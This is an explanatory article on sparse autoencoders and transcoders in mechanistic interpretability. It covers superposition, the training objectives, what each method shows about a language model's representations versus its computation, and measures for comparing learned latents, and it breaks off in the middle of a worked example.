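# What sparse autoencoders and transcoders claim about a neural network: representation and computation

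## What are sparse autoencoders and transcoders trained to do?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained neural networks by taking apart their internal workings. Each is a small network that researchers train on numbers recorded inside a larger one, usually a language model, without changing the larger network's weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an internal vector of the model as a sum of a few learned directions. A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input, also using a few learned directions. Both are commonly called "dictionaries", after their list of directions.

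Researchers usually interpret an SAE as showing what a network represents and a transcoder as showing how it computes. How well the training supports this interpretation depends on what each model receives as input and what it is trained to reproduce.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes for a particular input, as opposed to its weights, which stay the same for every input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token's vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part) processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting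 it. The running total is called the residual stream, and the case for transcoders depends on the fact that, at any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier components have added.

The MLP layer reads a vector x and produces a vector y in two stages:

h = σ(W_in x + b_in)

y = W_out h + b_out

The entries of h are the hidden neurons. The function σ is nonlinear and acts on each neuron separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron k has an input direction n_k (a row of W_in), which determines how strongly it fires, and an output direction o_k (a column of W_out), which it adds to y in proportion to how strongly it fires. Real models also normalise the residual stream before it enters the MLP, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the normalised vector as x.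 In models with gated neurons, such as Gemma 3, each neuron has two input weight vectors, which *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) combines into input directions.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

People mostly can't read h directly, because many neurons don't stand for one recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The residual stream is even harder to read because it has no neurons. Its individual coordinates have no special status, since rotating its axes and adjusting the weights that read and write it would give the same model.

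*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so a network can represent more features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its overlapping neighbours look faintly active too. Interference is a small problem if most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored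 four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example of why recovering features well takes both sparsity and a ReLU. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on/off features f₁ and f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are on and cancel. If each is on independently with probability p, the share of variance recovered is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout recovers only half the variance, however rare the features are.

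Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of their toy results would carry over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Still, the superposition hypothesis gave researchers a concrete approach to try. If activations are sparse sums of many overlapping directions, researchers could look for a set of directions that can rebuild any activation using only a few at a time.

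### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE carries out this search with one wide hidden layer. For an activation vector a, recorded at some chosen place in the model, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z usually has far more entries than a, and each entry is called a latent. Latent i has an activation z_i, an encoder direction e_i (a row of W_enc), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction d_i (a column of W_dec), which it contributes to the reconstruction â. Many papers call these units features. Shi and colleagues call them latents because it remains to be established whether a unit corresponds to a feature of the network, and this report does the same.

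Training adjusts all the weights of the dictionary to minimise

L_SAE = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large set of activations. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The L1 term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latent activations, and the constant λ fixes how much reconstruction error is worth accepting for a smaller sum. Sparsity does the real work in this formula. Without the penalty, a dictionary twice as wide as a could reconstruct perfectly by giving each coordinate one latent for its positive values and one for its negative values, and nobody would have learned anything. (Trainers commonly hold the decoder directions at length one. Otherwise the dictionary could dodge the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions to match.)

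People usually want to control L0, the average number of latents active on an input. Because L0 is a count, it has no useful gradient for training, so the L1 term stands in for it. The L1 term also penalises large activations, which makes the trained latents activate systematically too weakly. A TopK dictionary avoids this by keeping the k largest pre-activations (the values before thresholding) on each input and setting the others to zero, which fixes the count directly. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses transcoders with about 16,000 latents each from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. In the first eleven layers, between 70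 and 115 of those latents are active on an average token.

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the 512 hidden neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion recorded activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method because a more powerful sparse-coding algorithm might find structure that the model itself cannot access. An SAE encoder, which is one linear map followed by a ReLU, has about the same power as an MLP layer.

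### The transcoder

A transcoder keeps this architecture and changes the task. It reads the MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

L_TC = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The SAE and transcoder equations in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) differ only in the target vector. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders (dictionaries that cover several layers or models at once) as one scheme with different inputs and targets.

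"SAE" on its own therefore leaves something out, because the same method gives different dictionaries at different places around an MLP layer.

| Dictionary | Encoder reads | Target | Decoder directions lie in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP input | x | x | the space of x |
| SAE on the hidden neurons | h | h | the space of the neurons |
| SAE on the MLP output | y | y | the space of y |
| SAE on the residual stream | running total r at some layer | r | the space of the residual stream |
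| Transcoder | x | y | the space of y |

Researchers have trained SAEs at all these sites. Bricken and colleagues used the hidden neurons. Ge and colleagues used everything that writes into the residual stream (the word embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs). Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs, covering three sites in every layer of two of the Gemma 2 models. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compared transcoders with two different SAEs. To measure reconstruction, they used an SAE on the MLP output, which has the same target as the transcoder. To judge what makes latents fire, they used an SAE on the MLP input, whose encoder directions lie in the same space as the transcoder's.

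The SAE most similar to a transcoder is one trained on the MLP output. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained both on an image generator, using the same architecture and training set-up for each so that their errors were directly comparable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows their common aim with a test model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of known vectors, one for each active neuron. Both should recover those vectors, the SAE by decomposing y and the transcoder by approximating the map from x to y.

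A transcoder differs from an SAE trained on the MLP's output only in its encoder's input. The SAE encoder receives the output y, which is also the vector the SAE must reconstruct, while the transcoder encoder receives only the MLP's input x. In principle x is enough, since y is a function of x, but the transcoder encoder has to approximate the MLP's nonlinear computation with one linear map and one threshold per latent. A transcoder latent can therefore fire only when x lies far enough along some direction, whereas an SAE latent fires when y lies far enough along some direction, which can happen for a set of inputs x as complicated as the MLP makes it.

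### Why researchers introduced transcoders

SAEs gave researchers latents that they could often interpret, and the obvious next step was to trace circuits: which earlier latents cause a later one to fire? MLP layers stand in the way. Suppose there is one SAE on the MLP input and another on the MLP output. Latent i before the MLP adds its decoder direction d_i to x, and latent j after the MLP reads y along its encoder direction e_j. While latent j is active, a small change in latent i changes it at the rate

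Σ_k σ′_k (e_j · o_k)(n_k · d_i)

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons and σ′_k is the slope of neuron k's nonlinearity at the current input. With a ReLU the slope is one for neurons that are on and zero for neurons that are off. Change the input, and a different set of neurons is on, and the connection between the same two latents is different. The sum is long as well, because SAE directions tend to be dense combinations of very many neurons.

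Dunefsky and colleagues use a latent for Polish surnames to illustrate the problem. An experiment on one input may show that this latent activates another latent after the MLP. It can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish latent sometimes fires without activating it. Averaging over many inputs gives a general figure but doesn't explain what happens on any particular input.

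Anthropic described the proposed remedy in January 2024 in "Predicting Future Activations", a note in its informal research collection *Circuits Updates* (2024). The team trained sparse models to predict activations at one point in the network from those at an earlier point. They tried going from the neurons before their nonlinearity to the neurons after it, and from the residual stream before the MLP to the MLP's output. Both versions gave interpretable features, though the team could not yet say whether they were better than those of its SAEs. A version for attention was at an early stage. The team named easier circuit analysis as the main benefit. The same idea had appeared in a code library in 2023 under the name "MLP stretchers", also without much exploration. Later in 2024, Ge and colleagues applied transcoders to GPT-2 Small, and Dunefsky and colleagues trained them on models of 120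 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output, came afterwards, as did cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines cross-layer transcoders as rebuilding each MLP's output from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones.

The gain for circuit analysis follows from the sum structure of the residual stream. Take latent j of a transcoder at some layer. Before its threshold it computes e_j · x plus a constant, where x is now the input of that layer's MLP. That x is a sum of what earlier components wrote, including the output of each earlier MLP. Replace an earlier MLP by its own transcoder, and its output becomes a sum of decoder directions, each multiplied by an activation. The direct contribution of earlier latent i to later latent j is then

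z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Latent i contributes z_i (d_i · e_j) to latent j. The activation z_i depends on the input, while the dot product d_i · e_j depends only on the weights of the two transcoders. If the dot product is 0.4, latent i contributes 2 to latent j on a token where z_i is 5, and nothing on a token where z_i is 0.

A transcoder contains its own ReLU. Ge and colleagues argue that this nonlinearity is harmless, unlike the MLP's, because it is part of the sparse latents that people interpret. With SAEs, many uninterpreted MLP neurons lie between the latents being interpreted.

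Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from the split by working out what a latent responds to without reading the text. One latent in GPT-2 Small took input from earlier latents whose fixed weights linked them to the semicolon token. Through attention, it also took input from latents for years such as 1973, for an opening bracket and for surnames. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside citations that list several works. When they then looked at the examples, these supported the guess.

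The formula covers only the direct path through the residual stream and assumes that latent j is already active. To follow paths through attention, researchers hold the attention pattern (how much each token draws on each other token) fixed, so the analysis leaves out why the model attends where it does. Mazur and colleagues also freeze the scale of the normalisation steps and add each transcoder's error back in as a separate term. For the single input being analysed, the contributions then add up exactly to the latent's value before its threshold, apart from constant terms. This exact sum describes the modified model. Shi and colleagues stress that the fixed weight belongs to the transcoders and describes the original network only as far as the transcoders approximate its MLPs, with no bound on how the approximation error affects a given connection.

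The fixed weights can include interference weights, which are connections that arise because many directions share a small space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these as a central obstacle to describing circuits for all inputs at once. They studied graphs of single examples mainly to avoid this problem, since the activations on a single example show which connections are in use. A large dot product between two latents is therefore weaker evidence of a working connection than the 2024 papers' emphasis on input-independence might suggest.

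## What does each method claim about the network?

Someone who labels a latent "Polish surnames" might mean that it fires on Polish surnames, that the layer has a unit for Polish surnames, or that later layers use that unit to predict the next word. These claims differ greatly in strength. The usual contrast between representation and computation, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026) repeat in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, also groups together claims of very different strength. The table lists four claims about representation and four about computation, each set ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

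| Method | Claim | Support from a low training loss |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | The directions reconstruct the activations sparsely on this data | Direct |
| SAE | Each latent carries information about a property that people can name | Indirect, through sparsity |
| SAE | The latents are the units in which the layer encodes information | Weak, since other dictionaries may fit equally well |
| SAE | Later layers use those units | None |
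| Transcoder | The latents together predict y from x on this data | Direct |
| Transcoder | They still do so on unusual inputs and under intervention | Little |
| Transcoder | Each latent corresponds to a step that the MLP takes | Weak, since the loss compares only outputs |
| Transcoder | The latents are all the steps | Weak, since a small average error can hide missing steps |

### What SAE training supports

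Training can establish the reconstruction claim by itself. If the error is small and few latents are active on held-out data, sparse sums of these directions describe the model's activations on that kind of text. This is a real finding, because most sets of vectors have no such description. But the researcher chose the form of the description in advance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses an SAE is committed to features that are sparse and linear. Choosing a TopK or JumpReLU dictionary adds the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. A low error shows that a description of this form works, but the network may also have structure of some other form.

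The loss contains no term for surnames or any other property. People name the latents, usually by reading the texts on which each one fires most strongly. Sparsity makes this easier, since a latent that fires on one token in a thousand probably responds to something those tokens share. But the name may fit only the strongest activations. For example, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that the MLP neurons of Gemma 3 4B were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents on their strongest activations, but noticeably harder to interpret on samples from their whole range of activation.

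Calling the latents "the units in which the layer encodes" is a much stronger claim. The loss ranks dictionaries only by error and sparsity, and nothing in the network's training forces it to use the sparsest description of its activations. Some researchers nevertheless judge the methods by whether they find these units. *Sparse Transformer* can do so because its test model, unlike an ordinary language model, comes with a list of the vectors that the MLP adds together.

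SAE training does not involve later layers, so the SAE would be the same even if those layers ignored half of the information in an activation. Evidence that later layers use a latent has to come from experiments in which a researcher adds or removes the latent's direction and runs the rest of the model.

### What transcoder training supports

A transcoder's loss compares its outputs with the MLP's, but not how the two compute them. Training therefore pushes the transcoder to match the MLP's outputs only on inputs like those in the training data.

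A transcoder can predict an MLP's output perfectly on the training data and still be wrong about which inputs the MLP reads. For example, an MLP neuron might compute y = ReLU(x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are equal on all ordinary text because an earlier layer writes the same number to both. A transcoder latent that computes ReLU(x₂) predicts y perfectly, and so does one that computes the ReLU of the average of x₁ and x₂. Both latents match the neuron's activation on every training example, so they have the same error and sparsity penalty, and training doesn't favor either one. If a researcher then sets x₁ to 0 and leaves x₂ at 3, the neuron outputs 0, but the first latent outputs 3 and the second outputs 1.5.

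Correlations in real activations are rarely perfect, so training usually gives some signal about which input matters. But this signal is weakest in the cases most important to circuit analysis, because researchers test circuits by changing activations in ways that ordinary text does not.

Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs that they studied in their image generator with transcoders, without any error correction, and generated images for 512 prompts. The images were qualitatively the same as the original model's, and from this they concluded that the transcoders were faithful enough for circuit analysis. This test is harder to pass than reaching a low training loss, because each transcoder receives inputs affected by the errors of the ones before it. But it only tests outputs on ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show that the latents would respond correctly to an intervention, or that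 they correspond to anything inside the MLPs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "behavioural faithfulness" to mean that outputs match and "explanatory faithfulness" to mean that intermediate steps match too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same sorted list. He sees some reason for optimism because a transcoder replaces one MLP at a time, with one nonlinearity, and has to match the real residual stream afterwards. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. This is a good reason to trust the order of events from layer to layer. It is a weaker reason to trust individual latents, because a latent is a claim about what happens inside a single MLP, between the points where the transcoder has to match.

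What would it take for a latent to be a step? Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat a claim about computation as a causal claim. A network L implements an algorithm H if there is a map τ from the states of L to the states of H, and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H, such that

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the maps cover. In words, changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm. Their example is a small network that implements a circuit with four inputs. The circuit checks whether the first two inputs are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. In the network's first hidden layer, two units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The circuit's answer about the first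 pair corresponds to whether these two units have equal values. Once someone has stated this correspondence, it is possible to test it, for instance by giving the two units the values they would have on a different input and checking that the output changes as the circuit predicts.

Transcoder training does not match latents to the MLP's hidden neurons h, because those neurons do not appear in the loss. Someone who calls a latent a step in the MLP's computation therefore still has to identify which neurons carry it out.

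It is easy to say what some latents claim about the network, because they nearly copy a single neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looks for these in 13 public transcoders, counting a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, copies make up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all latent activations. They are much rarer in early layers. Some copies clearly matter to the model's performance. Earlier work had traced addition in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer, and removing the contributions of the latents that copied those neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

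The other latents look much less like steps. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, so it describes how the layer responds to small changes at a given input. In a ReLU transcoder, each active latent adds one term to the Jacobian, the outer product of its decoder and encoder directions. We can therefore compare the terms from any group of latents with the MLP's Jacobian. In Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron copies alone gave about the same figure, and all the other latents together gave about 0.05.

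The MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, so neuron copies are bound to do well on this test. But a latent that represented a real combination of several neurons should also add to the agreement. Olah expects even a good transcoder to miss part of the Jacobian, because superposition adds many small components that are mostly unrelated to the features active on the input. That could explain why the total is low, but not why the latents that aren't neuron copies contribute so little.

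The same latents also tend to change when researchers retrain the transcoder. Two transcoders with a million latents each, differing only in their random starting weights, had about 22,000 close matches, which accounted for 13.7% of activations. Around half of the matches were neuron copies. If a latent were a step that the MLP takes, we would expect it to appear in both transcoders. These experiments are limited to testing responses to small changes, not larger interventions. The paper also reports many recurring latents in JumpReLU transcoders that are not neuron copies and that nobody has yet characterised.

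Completeness is harder still to establish. The share of neurons with at least one copy rose from 78% to 93% as the transcoders widened from 32,000 to 256,000 latents, and then levelled off. A copy also covers only part of its neuron's activity, typically firing about a third as often. The size of the reconstruction error doesn't show whether the missing part matters. When the researchers kept only the most active neurons and trained one linear map to correct their combined output, the reconstruction error was considerably higher than with transcoders, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's. The transcoders evidently reproduced some parts of y that make little difference to the model's predictions.

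### What the encoder and decoder show

A transcoder latent's encoder direction is evidence about what the MLP reads from x, and its decoder direction is evidence about what the MLP writes in y. The two can concern quite different things. For example, a latent might fire on the name Michael Jordan and add a direction that makes words about basketball more likely. A researcher could label it "Michael Jordan" based on the texts on which it fires, or "basketball" based on its effect. This ambiguity is less of a problem for an SAE latent, which helps reconstruct the same vector that made it fire.

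The decoder gives more direct evidence than the encoder. The decoder directions, weighted by the activations, have to add up to approximately y. A direction that makes a large contribution is therefore likely to be present in the MLP's output, unless other latents cancel it. The encoder direction affects the loss only by determining when and how strongly the latent fires. In the example with x₁ and x₂, three different encoder directions produced identical activations.

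An SAE's encoder is even weaker evidence about the network. It shows how the SAE calculates its latents from an activation, but the network may not have any component that reads the activation that way.

A transcoder latent's encoder and decoder directions don't show that later layers use the MLP's output. The residual stream carries everything forward, including anything that no later component uses. A large dot product between the latent's decoder direction and a later latent's encoder direction doesn't show this either, because it describes a connection between two transcoders. A better test is to subtract the latent's contribution from the real MLP's output, run the remaining original layers and see what changes.

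### Modelling representation and modelling computation

Olah thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed in 2024 when they went from modelling representation with SAEs to modelling computation with transcoders. He says this in an informal note, with low confidence, but the distinction between representation and computation explains why the same kind of error can matter more in one method than the other.

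Olah writes that "much can be forgiven" when one models representation. A sparse autoencoder's latents describe a space of activations. If each latent has a clear meaning and together they account for the activations, they are a valid way to understand what the activations contain. The network's computation may be hard to follow in these terms, but the description won't mislead anyone. A transcoder can have equally clear latents and an equally low error while producing its outputs by a different mechanism from the network's, as Olah demonstrates in a toy experiment. That mechanism may behave differently from the network on unfamiliar inputs, where people most want to rely on an explanation.

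Olah's tolerance covers the modest claims made with an SAE, about reconstruction and the information in activations, but not the claims that the layer encodes information in these units or that later layers use them. People who make those last two claims can also be misled.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers have argued that this problem may doom the practice of decomposing one activation space at a time. They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the statistical structure of the vectors at a layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. They expect a method that uses only activations to find features of the activations, and they give four examples to support their argument.

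In the simplest example, a model takes two numbers, p and q, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations contain this curve, and a dictionary may include latents for it, although no computation in the model uses it. Real text is full of relationships that a model of limited size never learned to use, and activations can preserve them.

Even when the model uses a structure, a dictionary may divide it differently than the model does. Suppose the activations trace a curve through ten dimensions. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 latents, each for a short segment, while later layers treat it as 100 directions, with finer distinctions in a few important places. Most of the 500 latents would then match none of the 100 directions, and we couldn't tell this from the activations alone.

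The same idea applies to sparsity. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could have one each for red, blue, square and circle, with two active on every input. It could also have one for each of the four combinations, with one active on every input. Both reconstruct perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations, even though the model uses colour and shape separately.

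In the last example, ten hidden neurons together approximate the square of a number, and the output weights use only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation space. The activations also vary in other directions as a by-product of the approximation. An SAE trained on these activations can't identify which direction affects the output, because that information is in the output weights. The problem would be worse in a real MLP, where many such groups of neurons would overlap.

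Critics of the argument reply that researchers can remove a latent and check what changes downstream. If nothing does, the latent was probably a feature of the data only. They also dispute that the combinations of colour and shape misrepresent anything. Researchers can recover the effect of "red" by looking at "red square" and "red circle" together, and knowing that the model distinguishes colours and shapes is valuable even without knowing exactly how it divides them. In the ten-neuron case, the extra latents would still fire on the right inputs, and researchers could use a transcoder to look for the square in the MLP's output.

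The argument's proponents answer that the defence of the colour latents proves too much, because it would also make the raw neurons count as the right features divided up differently. The neurons describe the activations with no error, and every feature is some combination of them. (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* comes close to accepting this consequence, since it argues that the most active neurons are a better basis for interpretation than most researchers assume.) The proponents regard checking downstream effects as a concession, because they claimed that activations alone are not enough, and anyone who needs the rest of the network to identify its features agrees with them.

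They say that their argument is not conclusive, and that decomposing activations separately could still be a large step in the right direction. They also accept that SAEs don't always find combinations. If three colours and three shapes could all be active at once, the combinations would need nine active latents and the separate properties only six, so a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate properties. But they argue that whether the model itself uses combinations or separate properties need not depend on which takes fewer active latents.

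So the argument shows only that a low SAE loss doesn't prove that the latents are the model's own units. Whether they usually are is an empirical question that invented examples can't settle.

Transcoders have the same problem. For example, an MLP might simply rotate a two-dimensional space in which the data again happens to lie on a curve. A transcoder would do best by learning latents for segments of the curve and predicting the rotated segments, even though the MLP applies the same rotation to every point. The proponents accept that standard transcoders have similar faults, but they think transcoders are a step in the right direction because they capture more of the network's functional structure.

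*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* may have found a real case. The researchers took 1,500 common two-word phrases and looked for a unit that responded to each. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder latent contained the phrase. The figure for single neurons was close to zero. The transcoders clearly have latents for phrases, but the researchers are unsure whether the original model represents those phrases or whether the transcoders have picked up a regularity in the text.

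### Three conditions for representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation, and in that sense an SAE trivially describes what a layer represents. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses a stricter sense from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which a representation helps to explain what a system does. She proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property relative to a task: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She presents these conditions as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

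Her test for information is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty, so a probe with a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of information. To apply the test to an SAE or transcoder latent, one would give the probe only that latent's activation.

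Many latents will pass, because carrying information about a property is much easier than being specific to it. In the experiment with two-word phrases, the neurons averaged 0.988 as detectors (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but their strongest activations almost never involved the phrase.

Harding proposes testing whether a system uses information about a property by intervening on the activation. The intervention should reduce that information for every plausible way in which later layers might read it, and leave the activation otherwise unchanged. If the system then does worse at the task, it was using the information. For an SAE latent, the obvious intervention is to subtract z_i d_i from the activation, but this meets neither requirement exactly. Other latents may carry the same information, so the model may do just as well without this one even though it normally uses it. The direction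 may also carry information about other properties, so a drop in performance may have nothing to do with the property in the label.

The condition about misrepresentation exists because people also want to explain a system's mistakes. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model's activations can misrepresent parts of speech. To test for this, a researcher changes the activations so that they indicate a property the input lacks, then checks whether the rest of the model behaves as though the input had it.

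Suppose an SAE latent for Polish surnames fires on an English one. The network may be treating the name as Polish, or the SAE's encoder may have misfired on an activation that the network handles correctly. The latent's activation is the same in both cases, so only the behaviour of the later layers can show whether the network made the error.

Philosophers disagree about whether the condition on misrepresentation is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts a nearly identical condition on information and a closely related one on use, but rejects the one on misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also rejects Harding's view that representation is relative to a task. On that view, a surname latent might count as representing Polish surnames when the model predicts the next word of a biography but not when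 it completes computer code.

A transcoder latent's activation z_i is not a quantity in the original network, so a researcher must first decide where to apply the conditions. The network does contain x and y, so the conditions can apply either to the property that the encoder picks out in x or to the direction that the decoder contributes to y. On the input side, the test of use is to remove the property from x and see whether the original MLP stops writing d_i. On the output side, it is to remove the contribution from y and see whether the later layers do worse. Both tests need the original MLP, because running them with the transcoder in its place shows only that the transcoder depends on its own latents.

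If a latent passed the tests on both its input and output sides, we would have good evidence that it describes what the MLP takes in and what it outputs. It would still be unclear whether the latent is a step in the MLP's computation, because quite different combinations of hidden neurons could connect the same property of x to the same direction in y.

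## When does a transcoder latent have no matching autoencoder latent?

A researcher with a transcoder and an SAE for the same MLP layer can check whether they contain the same latents. Suppose the transcoder has a latent for semicolons in citations and the SAE appears to have none. That result depends on which vector the SAE reconstructs, how the researcher measures similarity, how much similarity counts as a match, and which two training runs they compare. Changing any of these can turn a match into a mismatch even if the network stays the same.

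### How to compare two latents

The cheapest comparison is between decoder directions. For two latents with decoder directions d and d′, the cosine similarity is

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

The decoder cosine of two latents is 1 if they write in the same direction and 0 if their directions are perpendicular. A transcoder and an SAE on the MLP output both write in the space of y, so their decoder directions can be compared. Chance produces only small values: among D random directions in n dimensions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine of roughly √(2 ln D / n), which is about 0.1 for 262,144 latents in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B. Decoder cosine doesn't measure when the latents fire.

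Encoder cosine applies the same formula to the encoder directions, so it compares what makes the latents fire. It is meaningful only if both encoders read the same vector, as when a transcoder is compared with an SAE on the MLP input. It can also be computed for an SAE on the MLP output, because x and y have the same number of coordinates, but the result means little because one encoder reads x and the other reads y. In training, *Gemma Scope* (2024) initializes each SAE's encoder as the transpose of its decoder, but drops this step for transcoders because their input and output spaces are different.

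Activation correlation works for any two dictionaries. The researcher runs both on the same tokens, records the activations z and z′ of the two latents, and computes

corr(z, z′) = Cov(z, z′) / √(Var(z) Var(z′))

Matching latents by the tokens they fire on requires a lot of text if the latents rarely fire, and the result can change with the text. It also doesn't compare the directions the latents write, which can be perpendicular even when two latents fire on exactly the same tokens.

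A fourth option is to compare causal effects by removing each latent's contribution separately and recording how the model's outputs change. If the changes agree across many inputs, the latents are interchangeable in how later layers use them. This measure is the most informative of the four but takes the most compute. It can also count two latents as a match when their directions differ only in ways that don't affect later layers.

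In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) chose decoder cosine partly because it takes little compute, and checked it against similarity of activations. For two SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small, one measure explained 87% of the variance in the other where decoder cosine was above 0.5. Both of those SAEs took the same vector as input, but a transcoder and an SAE on the MLP output take different vectors, so there is no reason to expect the two measures to agree as well for that pair.

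To compare whole dictionaries, researchers often report the mean of the maximum cosine similarities. For dictionaries with directions u₁, …, u_N and r₁, …, r_D, this is

MMCS = (1/N) Σ_i max_j cos(u_i, r_j)

The score is the average cosine between each direction in the first dictionary and its closest direction in the second. *Sparse Transformer* uses it to compare learned dictionaries with the known vectors of its test model. The score depends on which dictionary comes first. If a large dictionary contains a small one, the score is 1 when the small one comes first and usually lower when the large one does. An average of 0.7 can mean that every latent has a mediocre counterpart, or that 70% have a perfect one and the rest have none.

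Researchers also have to decide how many partners a latent may have. In the formula above, several latents can share the same nearest neighbour. A one-to-one matching forbids this. Researchers usually find one with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents to maximise their total similarity. If the dictionaries are the same size, every latent gets a partner, however poor the match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, stress that two latents can be assigned to each other on both their encoders and their decoders and still have only moderate cosines. One-to-one matching therefore also needs a similarity threshold. Researchers can also match groups of latents with groups, which is sometimes the only option that gives a sensible answer.

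### An example where the measures disagree

Suppose an MLP takes a number x, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and outputs y = |x|. It has two neurons and computes y as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A transcoder for this MLP needs two latents, because a single ReLU of x can't produce the V shape of |x|. Their activations are z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x), and both have the decoder direction +1. An SAE on y needs only one latent. Since y is never negative, a latent with activation y = |x| and decoder direction +1 reconstructs it perfectly.

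By decoder cosine, both transcoder latents match the SAE latent perfectly. To get the activation correlation of z₁ with |x|, we need a few averages. The mean of z₁ is 1/4 and the mean of |x| is 1/2. The mean of z₁² is 1/6, as is the mean of z₁|x|, because z₁ equals |x| whenever it isn't zero. The mean of |x|² is 1/3. So

Cov(z₁, |x|) = 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24

Var(z₁) = 1/6 − 1/16 = 5/48

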